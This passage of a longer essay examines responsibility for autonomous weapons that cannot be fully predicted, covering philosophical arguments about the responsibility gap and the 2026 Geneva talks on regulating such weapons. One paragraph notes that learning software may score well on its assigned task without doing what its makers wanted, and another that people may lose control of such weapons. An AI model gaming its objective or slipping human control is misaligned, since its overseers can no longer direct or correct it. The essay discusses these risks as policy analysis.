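If landmines count as autonomous weapons, then such weapons have killed civilians for generations, and the Zaporizhzhia strike was not the first case. Bondar's claim was narrower and covered only civilian deaths from one country's drones.

Journalists had announced the first attack of this kind before. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government had used drones and loitering munitions, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, to hunt down retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. But it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while choosing its own targets, and the manufacturer said an operator must approve each attack. The panel published nothing comparable to the code that Ukrainian specialists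 say they read.

A Ukrainian test near the eastern city of Bakhmut is a stronger candidate for the first known use of such drones to kill people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, writing in November 2026, dates it to two years earlier. Ten drones attacked a field and killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said AI had identified the targets. His word is weaker evidence than wreckage because a manufacturer has reasons to advertise his products, but he was also admitting to something many people find abhorrent.

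"We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the selected area. He could be that confident without knowing which soldier each drone would pick, because he expected only enemies there. Much as in Zaporizhzhia, people chose the area and software chose the object, but the risk to civilians differed because the areas did. Even a field full of soldiers may contain someone the law protects, such as a man who is wounded or trying to surrender. He can look much like the man beside him on camera, and an attack that kills everyone in the field will kill him too.

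## A proposal to accept responsibility for what cannot be foreseen

If the Ukrainian account is right, the people who sent explosive drones to a petrol station beside apartments are easy to blame for the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, but it is harder to find someone to blame when everyone has been careful.

Suppose the captain launches her loitering munition at the guns shelling the bridge. The drone has passed its legal review, and in testing it met the Army's requirement of fewer than one wrong attack in 1,000 flights. She sets the type of gun, the area and the time as the manual instructs. Twenty minutes later the drone misidentifies a flatbed lorry carrying irrigation pipes as a gun and hits the cab, killing a couple and their three children.

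*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023) separates easy cases from hard ones like this one. In an easy case, a programmer or commander uses the weapon to commit a crime. In a hard case, the weapon causes harm although nobody intended it or was careless. If it would be wrong to hold anyone responsible for that harm, there is a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for learning machines in general, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007.

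### Why there may be nobody to blame

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI deliberately bombing soldiers who had laid down their weapons. He asked whom a court should try for the war crime. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, summarise his argument as a trilemma.

1. Fighting a war justly requires that it be possible to hold somebody responsible for the people killed in it, especially civilians.
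2. The only candidates are the people who designed the weapon, the officer who ordered its use, and the weapon itself.
3. Blaming the designers is unfair, because they built the weapon to learn and choose for itself, so they can't predict or control what it does.
4. Blaming the officer is unfair for the same reason. She is like a commander whose subordinate disobeys her.
5. Blaming the weapon is pointless, because nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.
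6. Nobody is therefore responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the opening premise on respect for the enemy. Killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, he writes, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. He allows for accidents in which nobody is to blame. A weapon breaks his rule only if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. A drone that attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 flights might therefore not break the rule, provided that somebody answers for the other 999.

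Sparrow excuses the designers and the officer partly because the weapon is unpredictable. He also excuses them because the weapon he has in mind acts for reasons of its own, and he suggests that it might even bomb the soldiers to avenge other robots. He thinks weapons that merely pursue a target without supervision raise no new ethical questions. The captain's drone recognises one kind of gun and has no reasons for what it does, so the only thing it shares with Sparrow's aircraft is unpredictability.

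Unpredictability alone is a poor excuse. A soldier who lays a minefield can't predict who will step on a mine, but few people would conclude that he isn't responsible for the deaths. Sparrow says that with mines, nobody is taking responsibility for who gets killed. That may be true, and it is a good objection to mines, but people can be responsible for something without taking responsibility for it.

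### The moral gambit

In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who study the ethics of digital technology, proposed that people could close the gap by accepting responsibility before they use the weapon. They start from four conditions that philosophers commonly set for holding a person responsible for a result.

| Condition | What it requires | The captain and the family |
|---|---|---|
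| Intention | She meant to bring the result about | She meant to destroy a gun |
| Causation | Her decision caused the result | She launched the drone, but its software picked the lorry |
| Understanding | She understood the effects and their moral weight | She knew that wrong attacks happen, but not that this would be one |
| Choice | She could have done something else | She could have used artillery or kept the drone on the ground |

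They set the condition of choice aside because it concerns free will and has little to do with machines. The other three conditions are hard to meet when nobody can foresee what a weapon will do.

Taddeo and Blanchard think foresight is lacking for two reasons, the software and the setting. Software that learns may find a way to score well on its assigned task without doing what its makers wanted, and changes too small for a person to notice in an image can make it misidentify an object with high confidence. For the setting, they borrow an example from Holland Michel's UNIDIR study, in which a drone maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is extremely reliable, nobody knows what it will do there, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. As with testing, there are too many combinations of conditions to work through them all.

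They want "meaningful moral responsibility", which must be justified, fair and accepted. Responsibility is justified if the person intended the result and her decision caused it, and fair if she had enough information to weigh the alternatives. She accepts it if she takes any praise or blame as a judgment on her own character. On this view, a general who resigns because his office requires it has only nominal responsibility and may be a scapegoat.

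That standard rules out several easier solutions. Blaming the whole organisation would burden members who never shared its intentions. Passing responsibility up the chain of command would give it to senior officers who see only summaries and can't prevent what they can't foresee. Holding everyone who contributed responsible regardless of fault gives them all a reason to take more care, but this approach deliberately leaves out blame.

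A person takes the moral gambit when she decides to design, develop or use a weapon even though she knows that nobody can foresee everything it might do. She hopes that nothing bad will happen and accepts responsibility if it does. Nobody can order her to take the gambit, it can't come with her job, and she can take it only if she is free to refuse to use the weapon.

Taddeo and Blanchard also ask the armed forces to buy systems whose workings people can follow directly, assess how predictable those systems are, and make sure that whoever decides on their use understands both the technology and the place where it will operate. They call for records of how a system was developed, a justification for each use, measures to prevent deaths, redress for mistakes, and ethical audits.

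### Gambling with other people's lives

All this applies only to non-lethal weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard think nobody may take the gambit with a lethal weapon, not even someone willing to accept the blame, because that would be gambling with other people's lives.

For civilians, Taddeo and Blanchard rely on the principle of distinction, which protects civilians from attack at all times. A weapon that can't predictably tell civilians from soldiers doesn't respect that principle. Soldiers may give up their right not to be killed, but Taddeo and Blanchard say they do so on the understanding that the enemy will kill them intentionally and only where necessary. Soldiers therefore haven't agreed to die because somebody's gambit failed.

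Leveringhaus (2022) raises a problem for the argument about soldiers in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, in a discussion of human dignity. An artilleryman who fires a mortar at enemy positions may kill anyone there or no one, and it may never be clear why one soldier died and another lived. Leveringhaus sees no moral difference between this and a machine's choice of one enemy soldier over another. Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that the artilleryman at least meant to hit those positions, whereas a drone may attack something that nobody meant to hit. But a mortar can also miss and hit something that nobody meant to hit.

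Their case for protecting civilians is stronger, but their distinction between lethal and non-lethal weapons doesn't fit it well. They classify a weapon by its purpose, so one meant only to destroy equipment counts as non-lethal even if it might kill someone. If the captain's drone is meant to kill the mobile gun's crew, it is lethal, so she may not take the gambit and the Army should never have given her the drone. If the same drone targeted unmanned radars, it would count as non-lethal, and she might be allowed to take the gambit even though the drone could mistake the same lorry for a radar and kill the same family.

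Taddeo and Blanchard partly deal with this by requiring strong assurance that the risk of unintended deaths is as low as possible, but they leave the acceptable level of risk to later work. Once the answer depends on how likely the weapon is to kill civilians, though, its purpose matters much less. A lethal weapon that almost never hits civilians might be safer for them than a non-lethal one that often does.

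### Too little blame or too much

In *A Moral Bind?*, Chomanski (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that the proposal covers only non-lethal weapons, and asks how real armed forces would carry it out. He imagines an official, Jay, who accepts responsibility for a weapon that then causes serious damage nobody predicted. Jay may feel guilty, and outsiders may blame him. But Chomanski thinks an important part of responsibility is missing if Jay faces no trial, reprimand or other penalty.

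Chomanski expects Jay would face no consequences. His main example is the Kabul strike, after which the Pentagon punished nobody. He also quotes a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan, which described American military justice as largely self-policing. The system relied on soldiers' own accounts, and commanders decided whether a case went to trial, even though an investigation might call their own conduct into question. Outside pressure is weak too. Voters know little about foreign policy, and by one count he cites, only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time in 2010. If people who take the gambit rarely suffer for it, they will use the weapons too often.

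If armed forces did enforce the gambit, Chomanski fears that officers would become too cautious. He compares them with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which gets blamed when a drug it approved kills people but seldom when people die waiting for approval. In the early 1980s, an FDA team was ready to approve genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

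An officer could easily reason the same way. Suppose that launching a weapon would save ten people on average, with a 1 per cent chance of killing five others. Launching would be much better for everyone else, but it would expose the officer to a 1 per cent risk of disgrace, which she could avoid by doing nothing.

Chomanski's evidence for leniency is better than his evidence for overcaution. The Kabul case shows how an army treated its own people after a fatal mistake, but none of them had volunteered to accept blame. If they had signed an agreement to do so, they might have been harder to excuse. For overcaution, he relies mostly on the FDA and on United Nations peacekeepers. He cites the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica and two international lawyers who complained twenty years later that peacekeepers still feared penalties for acting more than for failing to act. He grants that soldiers may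 tolerate more risk than drug regulators. An army could also have both problems at once if it punished captains for mistakes but excused generals.

Chomanski doesn't want to abandon the gambit. He thinks any system of responsibility has to balance the harm from using weapons wrongly against the harm from failing to use them when they are needed, and that nobody has yet shown which error the gambit would produce.

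### Whether volunteering makes blame fair

Even if an army enforced the proposal perfectly, the proposal would still depend on the idea that people can make blame fair by agreeing to it beforehand.

People can take on some burdens this way. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend stops paying, even if she couldn't have foreseen it. But having to pay doesn't mean she was dishonest or careless with money. She owes the debt because she promised to pay it, whereas blame depends on what a person did and why. The captain's promise to accept blame doesn't change whether she was careful, and if she was careless, she deserves blame with or without the promise.

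This is a serious difficulty for Taddeo and Blanchard, because by their own standard, responsibility is justified only if the person intended the result and fair only if she had enough information. The captain volunteered, but she didn't intend to kill the family and had no warning that the drone would do it. They reply that the gambit replaces attributing responsibility with accepting it. But the family's relatives may want to know whether she did anything wrong, and they can't learn that from her acceptance of responsibility.

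Making responsibility voluntary also seems to favour the wrong people. Suppose two captains launch the same kind of drone. The first thinks hard about the risk and accepts responsibility, while the second refuses to. Taddeo and Blanchard would say that the second captain should not have launched the drone. But if responsibility for unforeseen deaths depends on accepting it, he is responsible for less than the first captain, although he behaved worse. To avoid this, they would have to hold him responsible because he launched the drone knowing the danger, and that reason would apply to the first captain even if she had never accepted responsibility.

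Volunteering may still be useful because it could make an officer read the test report before she launches, and it would be difficult for her to claim afterwards that nobody had told her about the risk. These are good reasons to ask for a signature, but they concern motivation and evidence more than whether blame is fair.

The gambit offers the victims much less. The family never agreed to it, and the captain's willingness to suffer afterwards did not make them safer unless it led her to take more care. Their surviving relatives would get the name of the person responsible and perhaps an explanation, which Sparrow thinks they are owed. They should also get compensation, but that doesn't require anyone to volunteer to take responsibility. Leveringhaus points out that the United States paid the families of people killed by Staff Sergeant Robert Bales in a shooting rampage in Afghanistan, even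 though he had left his base without permission and acted outside the chain of command.

### People who knew the risk

Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Miller (2025) holds politicians and commanders morally responsible if they decide to use a weapon that they know, or should know, will have unpredictable outcomes, and that decision leads to unjust harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Leveringhaus likewise thinks that the idea of a gap lets the people who deploy such weapons off too easily. They may not know what the machine will do at a given moment, but they know that it may do something unexpected, and they choose to put others at risk.

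Simpson and Müller support this view by comparing autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A child may be too young to be fully responsible for killing, but that doesn't excuse Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa. They think the same holds when the task is legitimate. Someone who lets a learner drive a car alone is negligent, and so responsible for what happens.

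The comparison works well against Sparrow, who treats the machine's partial independence as an excuse for the people who sent it, but less well against the captain. Her drone had passed its tests, so it was more like a licensed driver than a learner. If a licensed driver with a good record is sent on an errand and kills a child, people don't usually call the person who sent him negligent.

Another of Leveringhaus's replies to Sparrow doesn't help with this case either. On one view of killing in war, it matters much more whether the person killed had become a legitimate target, perhaps by posing an unjust threat, than whether anyone can answer for the killing. That view might justify killing an enemy gunner, but not the family in the lorry, who had done nothing to make themselves targets.

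### The risk or the deaths

Even if there is no responsibility gap, the people who knowingly field an unpredictable weapon might be responsible only for taking the risk, or also for each death that follows.

Suppose 1,000 captains each launch an identical drone with the same care. Each launch has a one in 1,000 chance of a wrong attack, and one captain's drone kills a family. If people are responsible only for the risks they take, all the captains are equally responsible, and the family's relatives have no more reason to question that captain than any other. If people are instead responsible for the deaths they cause, that captain bears all the responsibility, although she differs from the others only in luck. This is the problem of moral luck that the Kabul strike raised.

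Simpson and Müller offer a way to separate these judgments, starting with the example of a bridge. Engineers must make it strong enough for certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes, and inspectors must check that they have. If it collapses under conditions it should have withstood, at least one of the engineer, the inspector and the user is responsible. If a driver takes a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons, he alone is responsible. But if the bridge collapses after the kind of rainfall that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible, because making every bridge strong enough for that would use money that could do more good elsewhere.

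Drugs are different, because the maker knows that some patients will suffer. Suppose a malaria drug is acceptable if it makes no more than one patient in 1,000 hallucinate. Simpson and Müller hold the company responsible for the patients it harms, because it sold the drug knowing the risk. But if the drug meets the standard, the company isn't to blame.

The captain's drone is more like the drug than the bridge. The manufacturer, the officials who approved it and the captain all knew that it would sometimes attack the wrong thing. On this account they are responsible for the family's deaths, and should explain what happened and pay compensation. But none of them is to blame if one wrong attack in 1,000 was an acceptable standard and the drone met it. That seems better than blaming the captain for something a careful person couldn't have avoided, or telling the relatives that nobody is responsible.

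The officials who accepted the standard knew roughly how many wrong attacks to expect, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender, so they have to defend the total, while the captain has to defend only her own launch. Simpson and Müller argue that the main moral question about such weapons is whether they distribute risk fairly. The standard may be fair to the family if the drone put them in less danger than artillery would have, but it is much harder to defend if the drone made soldiers safer by putting farmers in more danger.

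It may also be impossible to tell for some time whether the drone met the standard, because one death isn't enough evidence. A drone that made wrong attacks at exactly the permitted rate would have about an 8 per cent chance of making three or more in 1,000 launches, and about a 2 per cent chance of making four or more. So the Army might have to count four wrong attacks before it had strong evidence that the drone exceeded the permitted rate. Until then, everyone involved could say the weapon was performing as approved.

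### When unpredictability is reckless

Leveringhaus examines three common objections to autonomous weapons and finds none of them decisive. He rejects the responsibility gap for the reasons above. He doesn't think a machine violates soldiers' dignity by choosing among them, because killing in war is already impersonal and partly random. The third objection, which he had made himself, is that a soldier can decide out of pity not to shoot, whereas a machine carries out its program. He still thinks something is lost when no person can make that choice, but allows that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss.

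Leveringhaus thinks that using a weapon whose behaviour is inherently unpredictable is reckless in most of the places where states have recently fought, even if nobody programs it to attack people. An autonomous tank might run over a civilian on its way to a target. An autonomous submarine might mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. A robot that can learn might, after a child throws a stone at it, learn to treat children as threats. Once people have given up control of such a weapon, they may also struggle to regain it. He makes an exception for weapons used in extremely remote places.

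People are unpredictable too, as war crimes show. Leveringhaus replies that machines can't replace soldiers in every task, so human errors will continue alongside the new ones, that machines were unlikely to do better than people with the technology of the time, and that an armed system can do far more damage than one soldier. The last point is persuasive for a tank with a full load of shells but less so for the captain's drone, which has a single small warhead. An army could launch thousands of these drones, but the damage they could do should then be compared with what its thousands of soldiers could do.

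His charge of recklessness is more useful than Sparrow's responsibility gap because it concerns what people did before anyone died. But a person is reckless only if she knowingly takes an unjustified risk, and unpredictability alone doesn't make a risk unjustified. If the captain knows how often the drone errs in terrain like this, she can compare it with artillery, as Nathan Wood recommends, and the drone may well be the less reckless choice.

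If nobody has tested the drone in such terrain, the true rate could be one in 1,000 or one in 20, and she can't make the comparison. In that case Leveringhaus's objection is very strong. Miller's version is a precautionary principle that people should hold back when they know too little about a weapon to tell whether using it would respect civilians. He doesn't think unpredictability always rules out human control, and he lists factors that reduce the danger, such as a small warhead, a short range, an area that civilians left long ago, and software that can't learn during a mission. He would still prohibit weapons that nobody can supervise and stop.

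The captain's launch looks defensible by these standards if the tests covered farmland and working lorries. If they covered only empty desert, she and the officials who sent her the drone took a risk without knowing how large it was, and it is fair to blame them, or at least those who knew where the tests had taken place.

### Signing for a machine in advance

Taddeo and Blanchard ask people to accept that they can't foresee everything. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests a way commanders might foresee more, called an advance control directive. In this document, a commander authorises a limited set of actions for a machine to take later, when no person can intervene. Devitt intends it for weapons that act faster than people can think, large groups of machines, and systems such as submarine drones that do almost nothing for weeks.

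The commander would prepare by working with the system in simulations, alongside lawyers, engineers and other specialists. The simulations would slow down a fast weapon and speed up a slow one so she could follow each decision. The directive would record what the machine can do, the terrain and weather it is fit for, the missions it may carry out, the legal duties that apply, and how much risk the commander is willing to take. It would also set out which behaviour the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander is. The commander who signs it would need to know the system in detail, while her superior would have to understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility. Devitt also wants commanders to answer for what the machine fails to do, which might reduce the overcaution that Chomanski fears.

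Devitt took the idea from medicine. People began writing advance care directives in the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding near the end of their lives, in case they could no longer speak for themselves. Citing Morrison (2020), Devitt reports some benefit for people with dementia and for elderly patients in New York during the Covid pandemic, but also much evidence that directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly as a patient's condition changes, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what eventually happens. She warns that armies should take this evidence seriously, since war is at least as confusing as the end of a patient's life.

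Devitt answers that machines differ from patients because engineers can limit what a machine does, and it won't change its mind about what was agreed. That makes a directive easier to carry out, but no better suited to events. When a patient's instructions don't fit, a doctor or relative at the bedside can notice and try to work out what she would have wanted. Nobody can do this for a drone without a radio link. In war, an enemy may also learn what the directive allows and exploit it.

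Medicine and war differ more in who bears the consequences. A patient's consent can justify stopping treatment because the consequences fall on her own body. If the captain signed, the risk would fall on people in the area who had never heard of the directive, so her consent can't justify it in the same way. Devitt notes that commanders may suffer moral injury, meaning lasting psychological harm from what they have done or allowed, but the family faces a much greater danger.

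Suppose the captain had signed a directive allowing the drone to attack one model of gun, in daylight, within her area, for forty minutes. The manufacturer would be responsible if the drone had flown outside the area, and the captain would be responsible if it had hit a real gun beside an occupied house because the directive didn't forbid this. But the drone stayed inside the area and classified the lorry as a permitted gun. The captain had authorised attacks on guns, and no clause in the directive could have prevented the mistake, because the drone didn't detect that it was breaking that limit. A rule forbidding everything unlisted would fail for the same reason. Responsibility for the mistake lies with the people who tested the software and decided that its error rate was low enough.

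Preparing the directive might still have saved the family. A captain who had to list everything that might look like a gun across twenty-four square kilometres could have asked a local farmer and learned about the lorries carrying pipes.

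## The Geneva talks: whether to prohibit weapons that cannot be predicted

Taddeo and Blanchard leave it to individuals to accept or refuse responsibility for an unpredictable weapon. Governments could instead agree that nobody may use one. They have discussed this in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. States extend the treaty by adding protocols. In 1995 they added one banning lasers designed to blind people, which were not yet common.

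Weapons that are too unpredictable to use are much harder to define than blinding lasers, and because the CCW works by consensus, any government that dislikes a definition can block it.

### What the Red Cross would prohibit

In May 2021, the ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used in a way that means their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

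The criterion concerns a weapon's effects, so it covers the people near a target as well as the software's choice of target. It also covers both design and use. A drone that kept learning during its flight might fail the criterion because of its design, while one that always behaves the same way might fail only because of where someone launched it. Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, gave radar-seeking munitions as an example of the second case, since the radar might be on infrastructure that civilians also use (AFP interview in Head Topics, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). He was less worried about warships that automatically shoot down missiles on the high seas, where the threats have identifiable signatures and few civilians are present.

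The wording seems to require people to understand, predict and also explain the effects. A drone with an excellent record could therefore fail the test because nobody can explain how it recognises a gun. This test is stricter than Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, which does not require an explanation.

The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting any that would be triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase that also appears in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender. It also expects police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

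Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These stay military, whereas a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while it carries troops may have gone back to carrying commuters by the time a drone finds it.

### How much is "sufficiently"?

The proposal doesn't put a number on "sufficiently", and there are at least two quite different things a number could measure.

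Suppose testers fly one drone 10,000 times and it attacks the wrong object 500 times. Its error rate is almost certainly between 4.6 and 5.4 per cent. They fly a second drone 30 times and it makes no mistakes, so its error rate could be anything from zero to about 9.5 per cent. The first drone is much more predictable, although the second may well be safer. If "sufficiently predicted" means that the forecast must be precise, the ban would cover the second drone and leave the first to other rules. If it means that harm must be unlikely, the rule is about danger rather than predictability, and states would have to agree on how much danger is acceptable.

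They would also have to agree whether to set the limit for a single launch or for a whole campaign. Keeping the chance of even one wrong attack in 50,000 launches below 5 per cent would require an error rate of about one in 975,000. Testers would need some 2.9 million flights without an error to support that figure, so a treaty that required such testing would in practice ban the weapon.

A delegate at the talks suggested a more workable reading, according to a United Nations transcript produced by speech recognition. A weapon should be "sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable to inform the human judgment", and its effects should comply with the law. The threshold then depends on the decision the user has to make. Suppose a commander may accept an average of no more than one civilian death per 100 launches from misidentification. She needs an error rate of no more than one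 in 500 if a wrong attack would typically kill five people in a lorry, or one in 4,000 if it would typically kill 40 people on a bus. This makes sense, but a treaty could not then specify one error rate for all weapons.

To enforce such a prohibition, somebody would have to measure how predictable each weapon is. The CCW has no inspectors, so states would probably test their own weapons, as they do now in their legal reviews. Under the treaty banning chemical weapons, international inspectors can visit a plant and analyse samples. Inspectors of autonomous weapons would have to test software that its makers could replace the following week. Türkiye said in September 2026 that it would not accept an interpretation of the experts' report that required states to share source code or training data. Without such access, other countries would have to rely on the error rates a government reported,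 or infer them from wreckage.

### Rules short of a ban

Risk assessment is a way to judge a weapon by whether its likely harm is tolerable, rather than by whether it is predictable enough. In 2019, states at the talks endorsed a principle that risk assessment should be part of developing such weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard, with Claudio Novelli and Luciano Floridi, later proposed a fuller scheme in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They would adapt a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to rank weapons by the likelihood and severity of the harm they might do, and governments and other interested groups would deliberate about how much harm to tolerate.

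Risk assessment has the advantage of treating a small warhead over an empty sea differently from a large one over a city. But assessors still need some idea of how likely the weapon is to hit the wrong target. If the captain's drone has been tested only in a desert, its error rate over farmland might be one in 1,000 or one in 20. If each error kills five people in a lorry, the average is 0.005 or 0.25 deaths per launch, a fifty-fold difference. A cautious assessor would use the higher figure and might refuse approval until the drone had been tested further. Risk assessment and a ban may therefore lead to the same result for weapons that nobody has tested properly.

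States could also limit what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. The Group of Governmental Experts' 2023 report already recommended limits on target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's *Rolling text*, a December 2025 draft, would have added a limit on how many attacks a weapon can make by itself. Such limits are easier to check than predictability, and they make prediction easier, because a captain's staff can learn more about six square kilometres than about twenty-four.

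The strike in Zaporizhzhia shows how useful a simple limit could be. A petrol station is not a military object by nature, so the ICRC's rule would have forbidden launching an autonomous drone at it, and lawyers wouldn't have needed to argue about how predictable the drone's neural network was. The rule would have helped only if Russia had accepted and obeyed it.

Another approach is to require meaningful human control, a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 introduced to the debate in 2013. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that the ICRC, campaigners and many governments want to prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without it, but the phrase has no agreed definition. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions. First, the system must respond to the relevant facts around it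 and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Second, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and her own responsibility for it. When the captain's drone hits a family's lorry, people can trace the attack to her, but the drone has failed to respond to a fact that mattered a great deal to her.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, considers an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects a key part of meaningful control, and thinks this understanding depends on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. If so, a treaty that required control could reopen the dispute about "sufficiently".

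Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that people who work inside such systems can exercise real control. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), she describes three obstacles: people tend to defer to what an interface shows them, they can't evaluate the mass of data behind it, and the machine works too fast for them to deliberate. A button to stop an attack doesn't remove any of these obstacles.

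The experiments on automation bias support much of this, as does the testimony of Israeli officers who said they spent 20 seconds on each name. But Schwarz's conclusion is too strong if she means that control is never possible. In 2003, one Patriot crew had time to check the flight data and spared a friendly jet, and another had learned to distrust its screen. An army can partly create those conditions. Schwarz's argument is therefore a stronger case against treating an operator's presence as control than against trying to give the operator control.

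Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the United States and Russia are among the countries that oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough. In a 2018 paper for the talks, the United States also argued that autonomous functions could protect civilians, for example by making a munition destroy itself if it missed. In September 2026, Russia said it saw no convincing reason for preventive restrictions, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it.

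They have a point about the law. Article 51(4) already forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as required, and the December draft would have prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit, "as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law, another name for the law of war). A government that already obeyed the law would have had to change little under the new clause. But the weakness of relying on existing law is that each government would go on judging its own weapons in secret. A limit on target types would do more to change that than another general duty to anticipate effects.

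### Predictable and still unacceptable

A session at a 2024 Red Cross conference included the more basic objection that focusing on predictability is unlikely to prevent awful outcomes. A bomb can predictably destroy an occupied apartment block. If an army's rules allow it to kill up to 20 civilians in an attack on one junior fighter, better forecasts may only help officers stay within that limit.

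Supporters of the ban can reply that no single rule has to prevent everything. The law already prohibits attacks on civilians and excessive harm to them, and those prohibitions are easier to enforce against someone who could foresee what a weapon would do. They are right that predictability helps, but the more worrying part of the objection is that focusing on it could draw attention away from how weapons are used. Governments have a limited number of days in Geneva, and a weapon that passes a predictability test may look acceptable for uses that nobody has properly judged.

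The talks cover only autonomous weapons, so they also leave out a large part of the problem. If an officer approves each name that Lavender marks and a pilot drops the bomb, a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not apply to the strike.

### What the experts agreed in September

The expert group's mandate was to agree by consensus on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft. The December version would have required those responsible for a weapon to be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, but it did not contain the word "predictable". According to the ICRC, the draft he circulated in July 2026 required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC urged states to keep those requirements.

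On 3 September, In den Bosch told delegates that some of them objected to terms with no agreed meaning in the law of war, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had tried to save the paragraph by explaining the terms. He had also changed a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon into a duty to ensure that they can understand it, because actual understanding was difficult to guarantee. The group adopted its report the next night. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the final text no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, or to design, development or ethics. It named Russia and the United States among the countries that had insisted on changes.

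The adopted text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch does not say whether the text kept the December clause against using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate. The summary by In den Bosch mentions a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood". That may be a weaker test, because a captain can understand a forecast of one wrong attack in 1,000 even if it is based on data from the wrong terrain. If she had to be able to anticipate the effects, it would be easier to argue that the forecast was inadequate.

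Human judgment, as the text uses the term, apparently does not require a person to review every target. The December draft called for a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly about how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, but not for human approval of each attack. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the adoption that the final text set no new legal standards and did not require "constant direct human control". Other countries may read the text differently, but they could not easily use it to show that a launch without a video link was forbidden.

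In den Bosch also recorded the group's understanding that its definition distinguishes between a particular formation that people have selected and a category of targets, much as the Pentagon's directive does. The definition therefore covers the captain's drone. It also depends on what a weapon can do, not its main purpose, so an army couldn't avoid it by calling the drone a scout.

### Two more years

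The report went to the CCW's review conference in November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. By September, 76 states had supported negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were full members of the treaty, a majority of its membership, but the decision required consensus.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. States did not commit to making the accord binding. The experts will recommend its legal status, and a binding protocol remains possible, according to A News. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted binding rules by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged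 that people could see the glass as half empty.

Austria had told a preparatory meeting in September that more discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Austria may be right, since the countries that removed "predictable" in September can block the word again in 2028. The new mandate still improves on the old one, because the group now has to develop an instrument rather than elements of one.

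Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks in Geneva had failed to produce a ban. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, and the Assembly can act by majority vote. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine or cluster munition bans, and an autonomous weapons treaty without them would leave out some of the countries most likely to use the weapons. It might still discourage manufacturers elsewhere and make the weapons harder to justify publicly.

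### The captain's drone under each rule

Suppose the captain's drone has flown 3,000 times over farmland in daylight without a wrong attack. She sets the same target, area and time as before, but this version has no radio link, so after launching it she can't stop it or see what its sensors detect.

| Proposed rule | Would it allow the launch? | How a captain who complied could still cause an unacceptable result |
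|---|---|---|
| Ban on effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Perhaps by day over farmland, if test results can make up for an opaque network; probably not in a town | The drone makes one of its rare mistakes and kills a family in a lorry |
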